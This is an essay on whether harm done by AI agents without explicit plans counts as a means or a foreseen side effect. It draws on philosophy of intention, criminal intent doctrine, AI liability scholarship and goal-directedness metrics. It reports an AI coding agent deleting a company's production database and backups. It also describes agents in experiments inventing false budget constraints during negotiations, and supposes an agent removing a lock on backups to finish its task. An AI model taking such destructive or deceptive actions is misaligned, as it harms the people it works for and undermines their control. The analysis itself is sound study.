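# Harm as a means in trained AI policies that have no explicit plan

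## Means, side effects and policies without plans

When someone pursues a goal and causes harm, the harm may be a means or a side effect. A means is an effect the agent brings about because it contributes to the goal. A side effect contributes nothing to the goal, whether or not the agent foresaw it. Philosophers and lawyers developed this distinction for people, who make plans and can usually say what they are. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now run commands on real computers and sometimes do damage there. The distinction is harder to apply to them because a trained system may act without any plan that an investigator could read.

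Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to finish moving a company's data to a new system. The migration has stopped because the disk is full. The agent runs a command that deletes a storage folder, and the migration completes, but the company's backups are gone. In case A, the backups were in that folder and took up most of the disk, so deleting them freed the space. In case B, the folder held old temporary files, and deleting those freed the space. The folder also contained a link to a second disk, which the command followed, deleting the backups there. The command and the damage are the same in both cases, but the loss of the backups is a means to finishing the migration only in case A.

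Something close to case B happened in April 2026. A coding agent, the Cursor tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task and lists a 30-hour outage among the results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the cloud provider's interface wiped the backups after the main database was deleted, so their loss looks like a side effect. The loss of the database is harder to classify, because calling it a mistake doesn't explain what the deletion was for.

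An engineer who inspects the disk can find out how the space came free, but not whether the loss of the backups was a means. An agent with a fixed habit of deleting every folder with a certain name would also have freed the space in case A, by luck. To call the loss a means is to say that the agent deleted the backups *because* doing so would free space. We know roughly what that "because" refers to when the agent is a person.

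### Two accounts of acting for an end

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives the person's reason for acting and not evidence or a mere cause. Her main example is a man working the handle of a pump. He moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps water to fill the house's supply, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each purpose answers the question "Why?" about the action before it.

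It may be just as true that the man is clicking out a rhythm with the handle or casting an odd shadow on the rock behind him, but these descriptions are not part of the chain of answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the descriptions in the chain are connected by "because" and not just by "and".

In case A, the agent deletes the folder to remove the backups, and removes the backups to free space so that it can finish the migration. In case B, it deletes the folder to remove the temporary files, and removing the backups is not one of its reasons. Anscombe adds that nobody can claim to do one thing in order to bring about another while granting that the other will not follow. If the agent in case A learned that the backups take up no space, it would no longer have a reason to delete them. The agent in case B would still have the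 same reason to delete the folder.

Michael Thompson notes in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that this order of answers reverses the order in which a person reasons from an end to the means. Someone starting from the unfinished migration would arrive at the need for space and then at the backups. The answers therefore look very much like a plan in reverse order.

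In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) starts from the idea that "we are planning creatures". People plan in advance what they will do, and these plans coordinate their later conduct in ways that ordinary desires do not. An intention is typically part of such a plan. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman compares two wartime bombers. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy population. The other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will destroy the school next door. Both pilots knowingly kill the children, but the deaths are part of only the first pilot's plan.

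Three features of intention that Bratman picked out help explain what it means for an effect to have a place in the plan. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet, 2023) lists them and notes that a person's attitude to a side effect lacks them. A person who intends something has to work out how to do it, rules out incompatible options for as long as they keep the intention, and usually tries to carry it out. An agent that intends to remove the backups has to locate them and get permission to delete them. It cannot also adopt a step that copies them back onto the same disk, and if some survive the first attempt, it has a reason to try again. None of this holds in case B, where a command that happened to spare the backups would suit the agent just as well.

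### Why a plan seems necessary

Bratman's account explicitly requires a plan, a state that lasts from decision to action and informs the agent's reasoning in between. Anscombe's account requires one less directly. For her, an action is intentional only if the question "Why?" applies to it, and the question does not apply if the agent did not know it was performing the action or knew only by observing itself. Someone who acts intentionally knows what they are doing, and for what purpose, without having to observe themselves.

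A system that only outputs commands produces no answer to the question "Why?" A language model will readily produce one, but it may have inferred the answer from the record of its own commands. Anscombe compares a shopper's list with one made by a detective who follows the shopper and records what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in the list. A model's explanation of its own action could be like the detective's list, which describes the purchases but didn't guide them.

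Both requirements are weaker than they seem. Anscombe says it would be absurd to set out a person's practical reasoning in full, because the point is to describe an order among actions, not a psychological process. The pumping man need not have recited the steps to himself. Speaks (2004) objects in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that even the knowledge requirement is too strong, since people who deceive themselves act intentionally but are wrong about why. If so, an action can have a purpose even when the person gives a false answer to "Why?", and the purpose must lie in something other than the answer.

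In Bratman's favour, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that a person can wave an arm intentionally without planning it in advance. Bratman describes someone playing two linked video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each while knowing that it is impossible to hit both. The player can sensibly try for both targets, but given that knowledge, it would be irrational to intend to hit both. Bratman concludes that a player who hits one target does so intentionally without having intended to hit it. A skilled player can therefore steer towards a result that is not part of their plan, although on his view they must still intend something.

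These concessions leave open the possibility of purposes without an explicit plan. An explicit plan here means a sequence of future steps and their purpose, written out or otherwise stored where someone or something can read and use it. The concessions do not establish what such a purpose would consist of in a machine.

### Policies, training and language-model agents

A policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. In a modern AI system, a neural network computes this mapping, and its millions or billions of adjustable numbers determine which action follows each observation. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the system acts, a scoring procedure grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make actions that led to high scores more likely.

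A policy might encounter many full disks during training. In some runs it happens to delete large folders, the task then succeeds, and the run gets a high score. Training makes such deletions more common, so the final network tends to delete large folders when a disk is full. The deletions became more common because they freed space, but nothing in the network has to represent freeing space as their purpose.

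A language model is a network that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a large amount of existing text and then by other methods, including reward. By itself it only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, or scaffold, which is ordinary software that builds the prompt, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. The scaffold repeats a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. In the backup example, the model receives the operator's request and the error message about the full disk. It writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the output is returned to the model. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) usually stay fixed during this loop, and only its input text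 changes.

Bratman notes in a footnote that "plan" can refer to a state that an agent is in or to an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions. He means the state. A policy is a function from circumstances to actions, so in the abstract sense every policy is a plan, even a thermostat's. This sense doesn't help us interpret a single action, because the function specifies what the system does in each circumstance but not what the action is for. It is more useful to look at what the same function specifies for other circumstances. For example, an experimenter can check whether the agent would delete the backups if they took up no room.

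### Three senses of "no explicit plan"

People who say a system has no explicit plan may mean different things. Often they mean that it did not write one down. In that case, the agent's log contains the command but no statement of later steps or their purpose, either in its notes or in its chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes as reasoning before it acts.

An engineer may instead mean that the system has no built-in planning algorithm. Many chess programs have one that generates possible moves, works out the replies, and compares the resulting positions. A plain policy network goes from observation to action with no such procedure in its design.

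An interpretability researcher may use "no explicit plan" in a stronger sense, to mean that no internal activity both represents a later step or goal and helps produce the action. A network could contain such a representation even if its designers never built in a planner, because training can create structures that nobody specified.

A system can lack one of these and have another. A chess program can search dozens of moves ahead and print only the move it chooses. A language model has no chess-style search in its basic design, but it can write a detailed plan and follow it, or write one and then act in a way that has little to do with it. Its internal activity can also carry information about what it will do next when it has written no plan. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's next sub-task could be read from its activity a few tokens before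 it began writing the code. A log with no plan in it, or a design document with no planner, is therefore weak evidence that the loss of the backups had no purpose.

Some writers would stop the inquiry earlier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that large language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, take this worry seriously, but they note that researchers who avoid the word "intention" tend to write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something, and it is not clear what that means. They instead define intention in a way that an experimenter can test on behaviour. That seems better for the backup example, because the practical questions there depend on whether the agent's deleting the backups is sensitive to what the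 deletion achieves, not on whether the agent has a mind.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose the company locks its backups against deletion. In case B, the agent can still delete the temporary files and free the space, so the lock doesn't affect its task. In case A, the lock obstructs the migration. An agent that was deleting the backups as a means now has a reason to remove the lock or find something else to delete, perhaps with worse results. A policy that had only learned to run the command might run it again, fail and stop. Anyone deciding how far to trust the lock would want to know which kind of policy the agent had.

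The two cases also need different remedies. In case B, the agent has a harmless alternative that works just as well for the task, so even a slight tendency to protect backups would be enough once it had the right information. Engineers can also cut the link between the folders. The PocketOS founder's complaint of "systemic failures" among AI and digital service providers, reported by Tom's Hardware, is a diagnosis of this sort. In case A, warning the agent that the backups will disappear doesn't give it a less harmful way to finish. The operator has to supply more disk space, or the developer has to train a policy that leaves the migration unfinished when completing it would require deleting the backups.

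The distinction also matters for blame. Many people hold that harm as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out this view, though foreseen and unwanted results complicate it in both ethics and law. When an AI system causes harm, much of the blame will fall on people. In case B, an investigator would ask who let one command reach the backups, and in case A, who trained or instructed the agent in a way that made finishing the job count for more than the company's data.

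Several kinds of evidence can help show whether the agent deleted the backups because doing so would free disk space. Lawyers and philosophers have criteria for what someone would need to show. An observer can treat the agent as having a goal and test the resulting predictions, or calculate whether it would still delete the backups if the space were already free. Developers can look at what training rewarded, though a habit may persist after it stops being useful. Experimenters can change the prompt or the disk and run the agent again. Researchers can compare any reasons the agent gives with activity inside the network. Investigators of real incidents have had to combine such methods, usually with incomplete records. They also have to decide whose purpose they have found, since it might belong to the policy, the training process that shaped it, the character expressed in the model's text,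 or the larger system that includes the model, its scaffold, its memory and other model instances.

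## How law and ethics separate means from foreseen side effects

Criminal law has long classified harms by the offender's state of mind. The most serious category is direct intent, which the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have partly adopted, calls purpose. A person acts purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause the result, even if they think it unlikely. In an Oxford University Press example for law students, Peter puts peanut oil on his enemy's toothbrush, hoping that she is allergic to it. She is, and she dies. Peter intended to kill her even if he expected the plan to fail.

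Direct intent covers the means a person uses as well as the end they want. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though the bribe was only a means to that exposure.

A harm that the offender did not aim at can also count as intended. Jeremy Bentham coined the term oblique intent for such results, but it has been hard to say since then how strongly the offender must have expected them. The leading English authority is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury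 that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. It confirmed that jurors may find the intention needed for murder only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this. Lord Steyn accepted that this rule might clear a terrorist of murder when the bomb kills a member of the disposal team, since the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain.

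The American categories are similar. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware that a result is "practically certain" acts with knowledge, which ranks just below purpose. Recklessness comes next and means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Whether taking the risk was acceptable depends on an outside standard, and the conduct must depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Negligence requires only that the person should have been aware of the risk.

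### The bomb on the insured plane

The Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms in England and Wales, illustrates oblique intent with the example of someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. In Ashton's version, the bomber owns the plane and knows that the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. The insurer pays for a destroyed plane, so the explosion is a means to the money. The deaths are a side effect because the insurer would pay just as much if the plane were empty.

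Ashton uses the case to test definitions of intent meant for software as well as people. Under these definitions, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The agent also directly intends any intermediate result that its actions cause and that is necessary for something else it intends. Ashton calls this second kind means-end intent, and it includes the explosion.

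Oblique intent presupposes that the agent directly intends something. The agent obliquely intends a further result if, by its own estimate, that result is almost certain given the action, or almost certain given that the action achieves its aim. These probabilities can be very different. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, considers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of detonating:

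P(deaths | bomb planted) = 0.015

P(deaths | bomb planted and insurance collected) = 1

The deaths are unlikely, but they occur in every outcome in which the owner gets the money, so the owner obliquely intends them. Otherwise a bomber could avoid a finding of intent by buying unreliable explosives. The owner's intent is the same if the bomb fails to go off, or if undercover police sold the owner a fake, because it depends on the probability the owner believed in. The direction in *Woollin* mentions only the chance of death given the action, but the Law Commission's draft wording also covers results that the person knows would occur if they succeeded in their purpose.

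Ashton's definitions must be read carefully to separate means from side effects. A "necessary" intermediate result has to help bring about the end. If "necessary" meant only that the payment never happens without the deaths, the deaths would be a means too. Ashton also allows an aim to be implicit, so that an agent aims at a result if some alternative open to it was less likely to cause that result. But the plane's owner could have gone shopping instead, which kills nobody, so the deaths would be directly intended under this clause. The clause turns almost every avoidable side effect into an aim. Only the explicit version, which requires the agent to aim at or desire the result, is useful in the backup example, and it doesn't specify what aiming is in a machine. Ward and colleagues try to fill that gap with a formal definition of direct intent that excludes side effects.

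### Double effect and the closeness problem

Oblique intent prevents offenders from escaping liability by saying that the harm was not their goal. In the moral doctrine of double effect, by contrast, that can be part of a justification. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only under four conditions:

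- The act is acceptable in itself.
- The agent aims only at the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Bratman's terror bomber, who targets the school, violates the condition about means. The tactical bomber, who targets the munitions plant, may satisfy all four conditions if the plant matters enough. Both foresee the children's deaths as virtually certain, so oblique intent does not distinguish them, and a lawyer would have to look at the justification for each raid. The doctrine does not excuse the plane's owner either, because an insurance payment cannot justify the deaths, even though they are a side effect.

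An agent can redescribe almost any harm as not strictly needed, a problem Philippa Foot raised in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, with a party of cavers trapped behind him and flood water rising. The cavers have a stick of dynamite. They could claim to intend only to clear the opening, with his death a foreseen side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, because blowing him up is too close to killing him for the two to count as separate. But she saw that the doctrine then needs a criterion of closeness, and she relied instead on the idea that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them.

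Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem for the terror bomber and the tactical bomber in *Morality and Consequences* (1981). The terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. His plan would work just as well if they lay motionless until then and got up unharmed. So, strictly speaking, their deaths are not his means, just as they are not the tactical bomber's.

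In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn instead asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them. The terror bomber involves the civilians in this way, even if he could have achieved his purpose without their deaths, whereas the tactical bomber has no use for the children. Quinn's test handles the cases of the bombers and the cavers correctly, but it does so by giving up the claim that the harm itself has to be the means.

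Case A of the backup example has the same difficulty. The migration requires removing the backup files from the disk, but it would work even if the company had another copy. If someone had saved one elsewhere, deleting the files would still have freed the space. On the strictest reading, deleting the files was a means and losing the company's data was a side effect. Quinn's version helps a little, since the agent acts on the backups for its own purpose, but Quinn was concerned with using people, and here the agent uses only their files.

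A more workable rule is to treat two descriptions as one result when they describe the same event in the circumstances. Erasing the only copy of something is the same event as losing it, whereas the passengers' deaths are a further event that the explosion causes. Under this rule, the loss in case A is a means. Philosophers disagree about when two descriptions refer to the same event, so the rule leaves some of the difficulty unresolved, but it keeps instrumental harm from becoming an empty category.

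### Whether intentions bear on permissibility

Some philosophers reject double effect altogether. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a place that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argued that it would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend. The pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and examining his own motives will not help him.

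T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that double effect confuses whether an act is permissible with how well the agent deliberated about it. In his view, permissibility depends on the reasons for and against the act. A bad intention is a fault in how the agent took account of those reasons, and it need not make the act impermissible.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the pilot is choosing a plan as well as choosing whether to drop the bombs. If he planned to kill the children, he would check that they were in the building and return if he missed. He can sensibly ask whether he may adopt such a plan. Quinn answers that someone whom an agent uses has a complaint that a bystander lacks, because the agent treats them as material for his purposes.

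The reply about plans is convincing when different plans would lead to different conduct. It is weaker for a single act with no possible follow-up, where Thomson's pilot would do the same thing whatever he intended. Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right, the difference between means and side effects keeps much of its practical importance. Scanlon grants that intentions can help predict what an agent will do, and a company that has just locked its backups needs such a prediction.

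### Applying the doctrines to a policy without a plan

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have direct intent without planning. They discuss model-free agents, which learn from reward but have no model of the world to plan with. They borrow a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff: someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, and much of what people do intentionally is habitual.

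Belief is the weak point, because a trained model-free agent acts without predicting what will follow. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional if the person consciously formed the relevant intention at some point in the past. A driver who brakes at red lights without thinking originally learned to do so on purpose, but a policy that deletes large folders may never have had any intention. Ashton and Franklin also note that automatism, a defence that has cleared people who acted in their sleep, might exclude intention in model-free agents too.

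Oblique intent makes it matter less whether the harm was a means. Suppose the agent in case B had first listed the folder's contents, and the listing showed the link to the backup disk. If the agent foresaw the loss as virtually certain and ran the command anyway, a lawyer could treat the loss much as in case A. Ashton expects algorithms to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue one outcome single-mindedly and lack common sense.

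But someone then has to show that the agent foresaw the loss. Ashton suggests that anyone with access to an algorithm can observe its predictions, which isn't possible with a human defendant. That is true of a planner that stores a probability for each outcome. But a language model's network has no such list, and Ashton acknowledges that model-free learners may make no explicit predictions. The agent's log shows what information it received, but not whether that information led it to expect the loss. Recklessness raises the same problem, because it lowers the probability of loss that the agent must have recognised but still requires that the agent recognised it.

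Applying double effect requires knowing what the harm was for, as well as whether it was foreseen, because one of the doctrine's conditions is about means. The closeness problem is also worse for a policy with no explicit plan. A person's plan includes some description of what they are doing, such as "delete the old backups", but a policy that maps a full disk to a delete command may contain no such description. An investigator then has to choose whether to ask about large files, backups or the company's only copy of its data, and whether the harm counts as a means may depend on that choice.

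### Objective standards and functional intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for its actual intentions. The people who design, train and deploy the program would have to meet standards of reasonable care. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, for example, a court should ask whether the designers took reasonable precautions, as it would with a defective product, because it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot knew the claim was false.

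English judges once applied a similar presumption to people. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords treated a defendant as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. The ruling was severely criticized, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. Ayres and Balkin argue that the main reasons for looking at a person's actual state of mind do not apply to software. People who fear punishment for an innocent mistake may stop saying or doing valuable things, but today's programs have no liberty to protect and are not deterred in this way.

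That is a good argument about who should pay for harm. It doesn't help to identify means, since the presumption gives the same answer in case A and case B as long as the loss was foreseeable. It also fits badly with offences defined partly by intention. Spoofing, for instance, is placing orders on an exchange with the intention of cancelling them, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Honest traders also cancel orders, so the offence depends on the intention. Ashton points out that if a trading algorithm cannot have intentions, it is unclear whether it has committed the offence. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design agents to obey human laws. For a law like the one against spoofing, developers would need some account of what counts as an agent breaking it.

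Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without assuming that the system has a mind. Courts already attribute intent to corporations and infer people's intent from their conduct. Gervais and Nay would consider five factors: the system's autonomy, its persistence in pursuing a goal, whether its design induces people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and its deployment setting.

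They support the approach with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the experimenters introduced missing software, file permission errors, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent often changed its method but never switched goals. In the other experiment, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. Some agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

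The server experiment is evidence that the agent had an end, but not that any particular effect along the way was a means to it. The invented budget ceilings come closer to showing harm as a means, because an agent may make a false claim in order to get a better price. Gervais and Nay do not report whether the agents would stop making such claims if the claims could no longer affect the deal. Gervais and Nay's last three factors may be good reasons for holding a company responsible, but they are little evidence of what an action was for. For example, a system is not more purposeful because nobody can explain it.

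Gervais and Nay themselves oppose finding machines guilty of crimes. They would ask instead whether the people who released a system were reckless, given what they knew about how it pursues its objectives. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) likewise treats a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent and its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, but only to trace fault among developers, deployers and users. Such tracing may fail, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a clear gap in responsibility when AI agents direct crimes. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recommends strict or no-fault liability when the human and machine contributions cannot be separated. Under such liability, victims need not prove anyone's state of mind.

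Courts have also decided cases without settling what a machine intended. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. As Gervais and Nay describe the early ruling, the federal court in Florida focused on the company's design choices and the harm it could have foreseen, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software. This was possible because the software was deterministic and followed the programmer's rules. When a trained policy deletes a folder, it is not following a rule that a programmer wrote, so there may be no such intention for a court to examine.

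## Attributing goals by predicting behaviour

When no programmer wrote the rule behind a deletion, an observer can still try to predict the agent by treating it as having a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this method in *Real Patterns* (1991) and calls it the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. If the observer assumes that the migration agent wants to finish the migration and believes the disk is full, the observer can predict that it will look for something to delete, without knowing anything about the network's weights.

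The method takes little effort but is imprecise. Dennett says that in chess it usually rules out only about ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves. That is still far better than trying to calculate the next move from the state of the opponent's brain.

### When a pattern is real

A goal that predicts a policy's behaviour well might still be a convenient fiction. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which black and white stripes ten dots wide alternate across the page. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are wrong, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions still takes far fewer. With enough wrong dots, the list of exceptions becomes so long that describing the stripes saves nothing.

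Dennett extends the idea to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can run any computer program, including one that plays chess. An observer could predict the grid by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who guessed that the cells were running a chess program could instead predict its moves by looking for White's best move. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but they would have found a regularity that calculating each cell would not reveal. He considers a goal real in the same way as the stripes.

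Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich betting on the next dot, and there may be no fact about which pattern is right. They don't need to settle that to bet, but an investigator who has to say whether the loss of the backups was a means may need a single answer.

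### Goals as inner causes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in a person's behaviour also exists as structures in the brain. Ned Block (1981) defended a related view about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one of them might be intelligent, because they process information differently.

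Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but the programmers did all the thinking. A similar table, with one command for every possible state of the disk, could run the migration. The table would react to any change as a purposeful agent would, but it is hard to see how it could delete a folder *because* that frees space.

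Dennett denies that orderly behaviour must come from an orderly internal process. Selection can produce orderly behaviour from many small parts, as it produced birds' wings that conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. He cites Anscombe's view of practical reasoning in support. The lookup table would also pass his test, since "it is trying to finish the migration" is much shorter than the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so the question can be settled without examining its inner processes.

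Nobody will ever build Block's table, but a related problem arises in practice. Block's two systems always behave identically, whereas an observer sees only some of a real policy's behaviour. Two policies that match in all observed behaviour may still act differently once the company locks its backups. Even someone who agrees with Dennett about what goals are therefore has a reason to look inside the network, because what is there may help predict behaviour that nobody has seen.

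### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how well a system's actions can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves left or right.

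The hypothesis has to allow for a mouse that makes mistakes. For each level of success the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. In this example, these policies give a move *d*, when the cheese is at *s*, the probability

P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where U is the expected utility of the move and the sum runs over all available moves. The number β sets how reliably the mouse picks the better move. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the cheese. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses the value of β that predicts the mouse best:

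MEG = average of log P(d | s) − log(1 / number of moves)

Suppose cheese is worth +1, no cheese is worth −1, and the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two possible moves. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts that behaviour perfectly.

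If the observer doesn't know the utility function, they can search a set of candidates for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with policies that were optimal for the reward in a small grid world with a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the best score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward function predicted its behaviour better.

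### Comparing performance with ability

The 80% mouse might simply have a poor sense of smell. In that case, its score of 0.19 says more about its nose than about how hard it is trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

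The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the average for random movement is zero. If 0.6 is the best the mouse can do by smell, it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, which means it is fully goal-directed.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in Blocksworld, a simulated setting where a model measures and stacks blocks by writing commands. There were four main tasks:

- **Information Gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements.
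- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and Execute:** work out the same division and build it, while the environment randomly changes 20% of actions and adds distracting text to 20% of its messages.
- **Combined:** do all of this without being told the heights.

They measured each ability separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, the model could build a 17 cm tower given its measuring ability, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over the random tower out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

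The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although the shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Longer prompts did not explain most of the loss, since the Gemini models generally did better when led through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

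A commentary on the study, *GDM paper*, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the measure mostly saturated. The test therefore leaves little room to compare newer models. It also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model might have stopped measuring because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. Its low score would then reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of one.

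### What the measures leave to the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) alter the mouse example to show where such measures fail. If there is no cheese, wandering at random works as well as any other behaviour, so a mouse that moves at random looks optimal. A stone that craves cheese but cannot move also looks optimal.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may solve the problem of the stone, but they point out that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This seems a minor problem, because a zero here means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could also help.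 But a stone gets the same result at full ability as it does moving at random, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse scores zero again if the utility function counts only whether it ends up in the hole. If the function also counts how soon it gets there, the score can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the answer depends on how the modeller sets up the problem, and neither measure resolves this.

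Their objection about granularity is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Offering it other foods would rule out some of these goals, but the goal can always be described in more detail. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on the chosen variables. Any policy that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. They avoid this by scoring goals about the mouse's surroundings, not its actions, but someone still has to choose which features of the surroundings to include. In the backup example, that means choosing whether to describe the files as large files, backups or the company's only copy, which is the same choice that made the closeness problem difficult.

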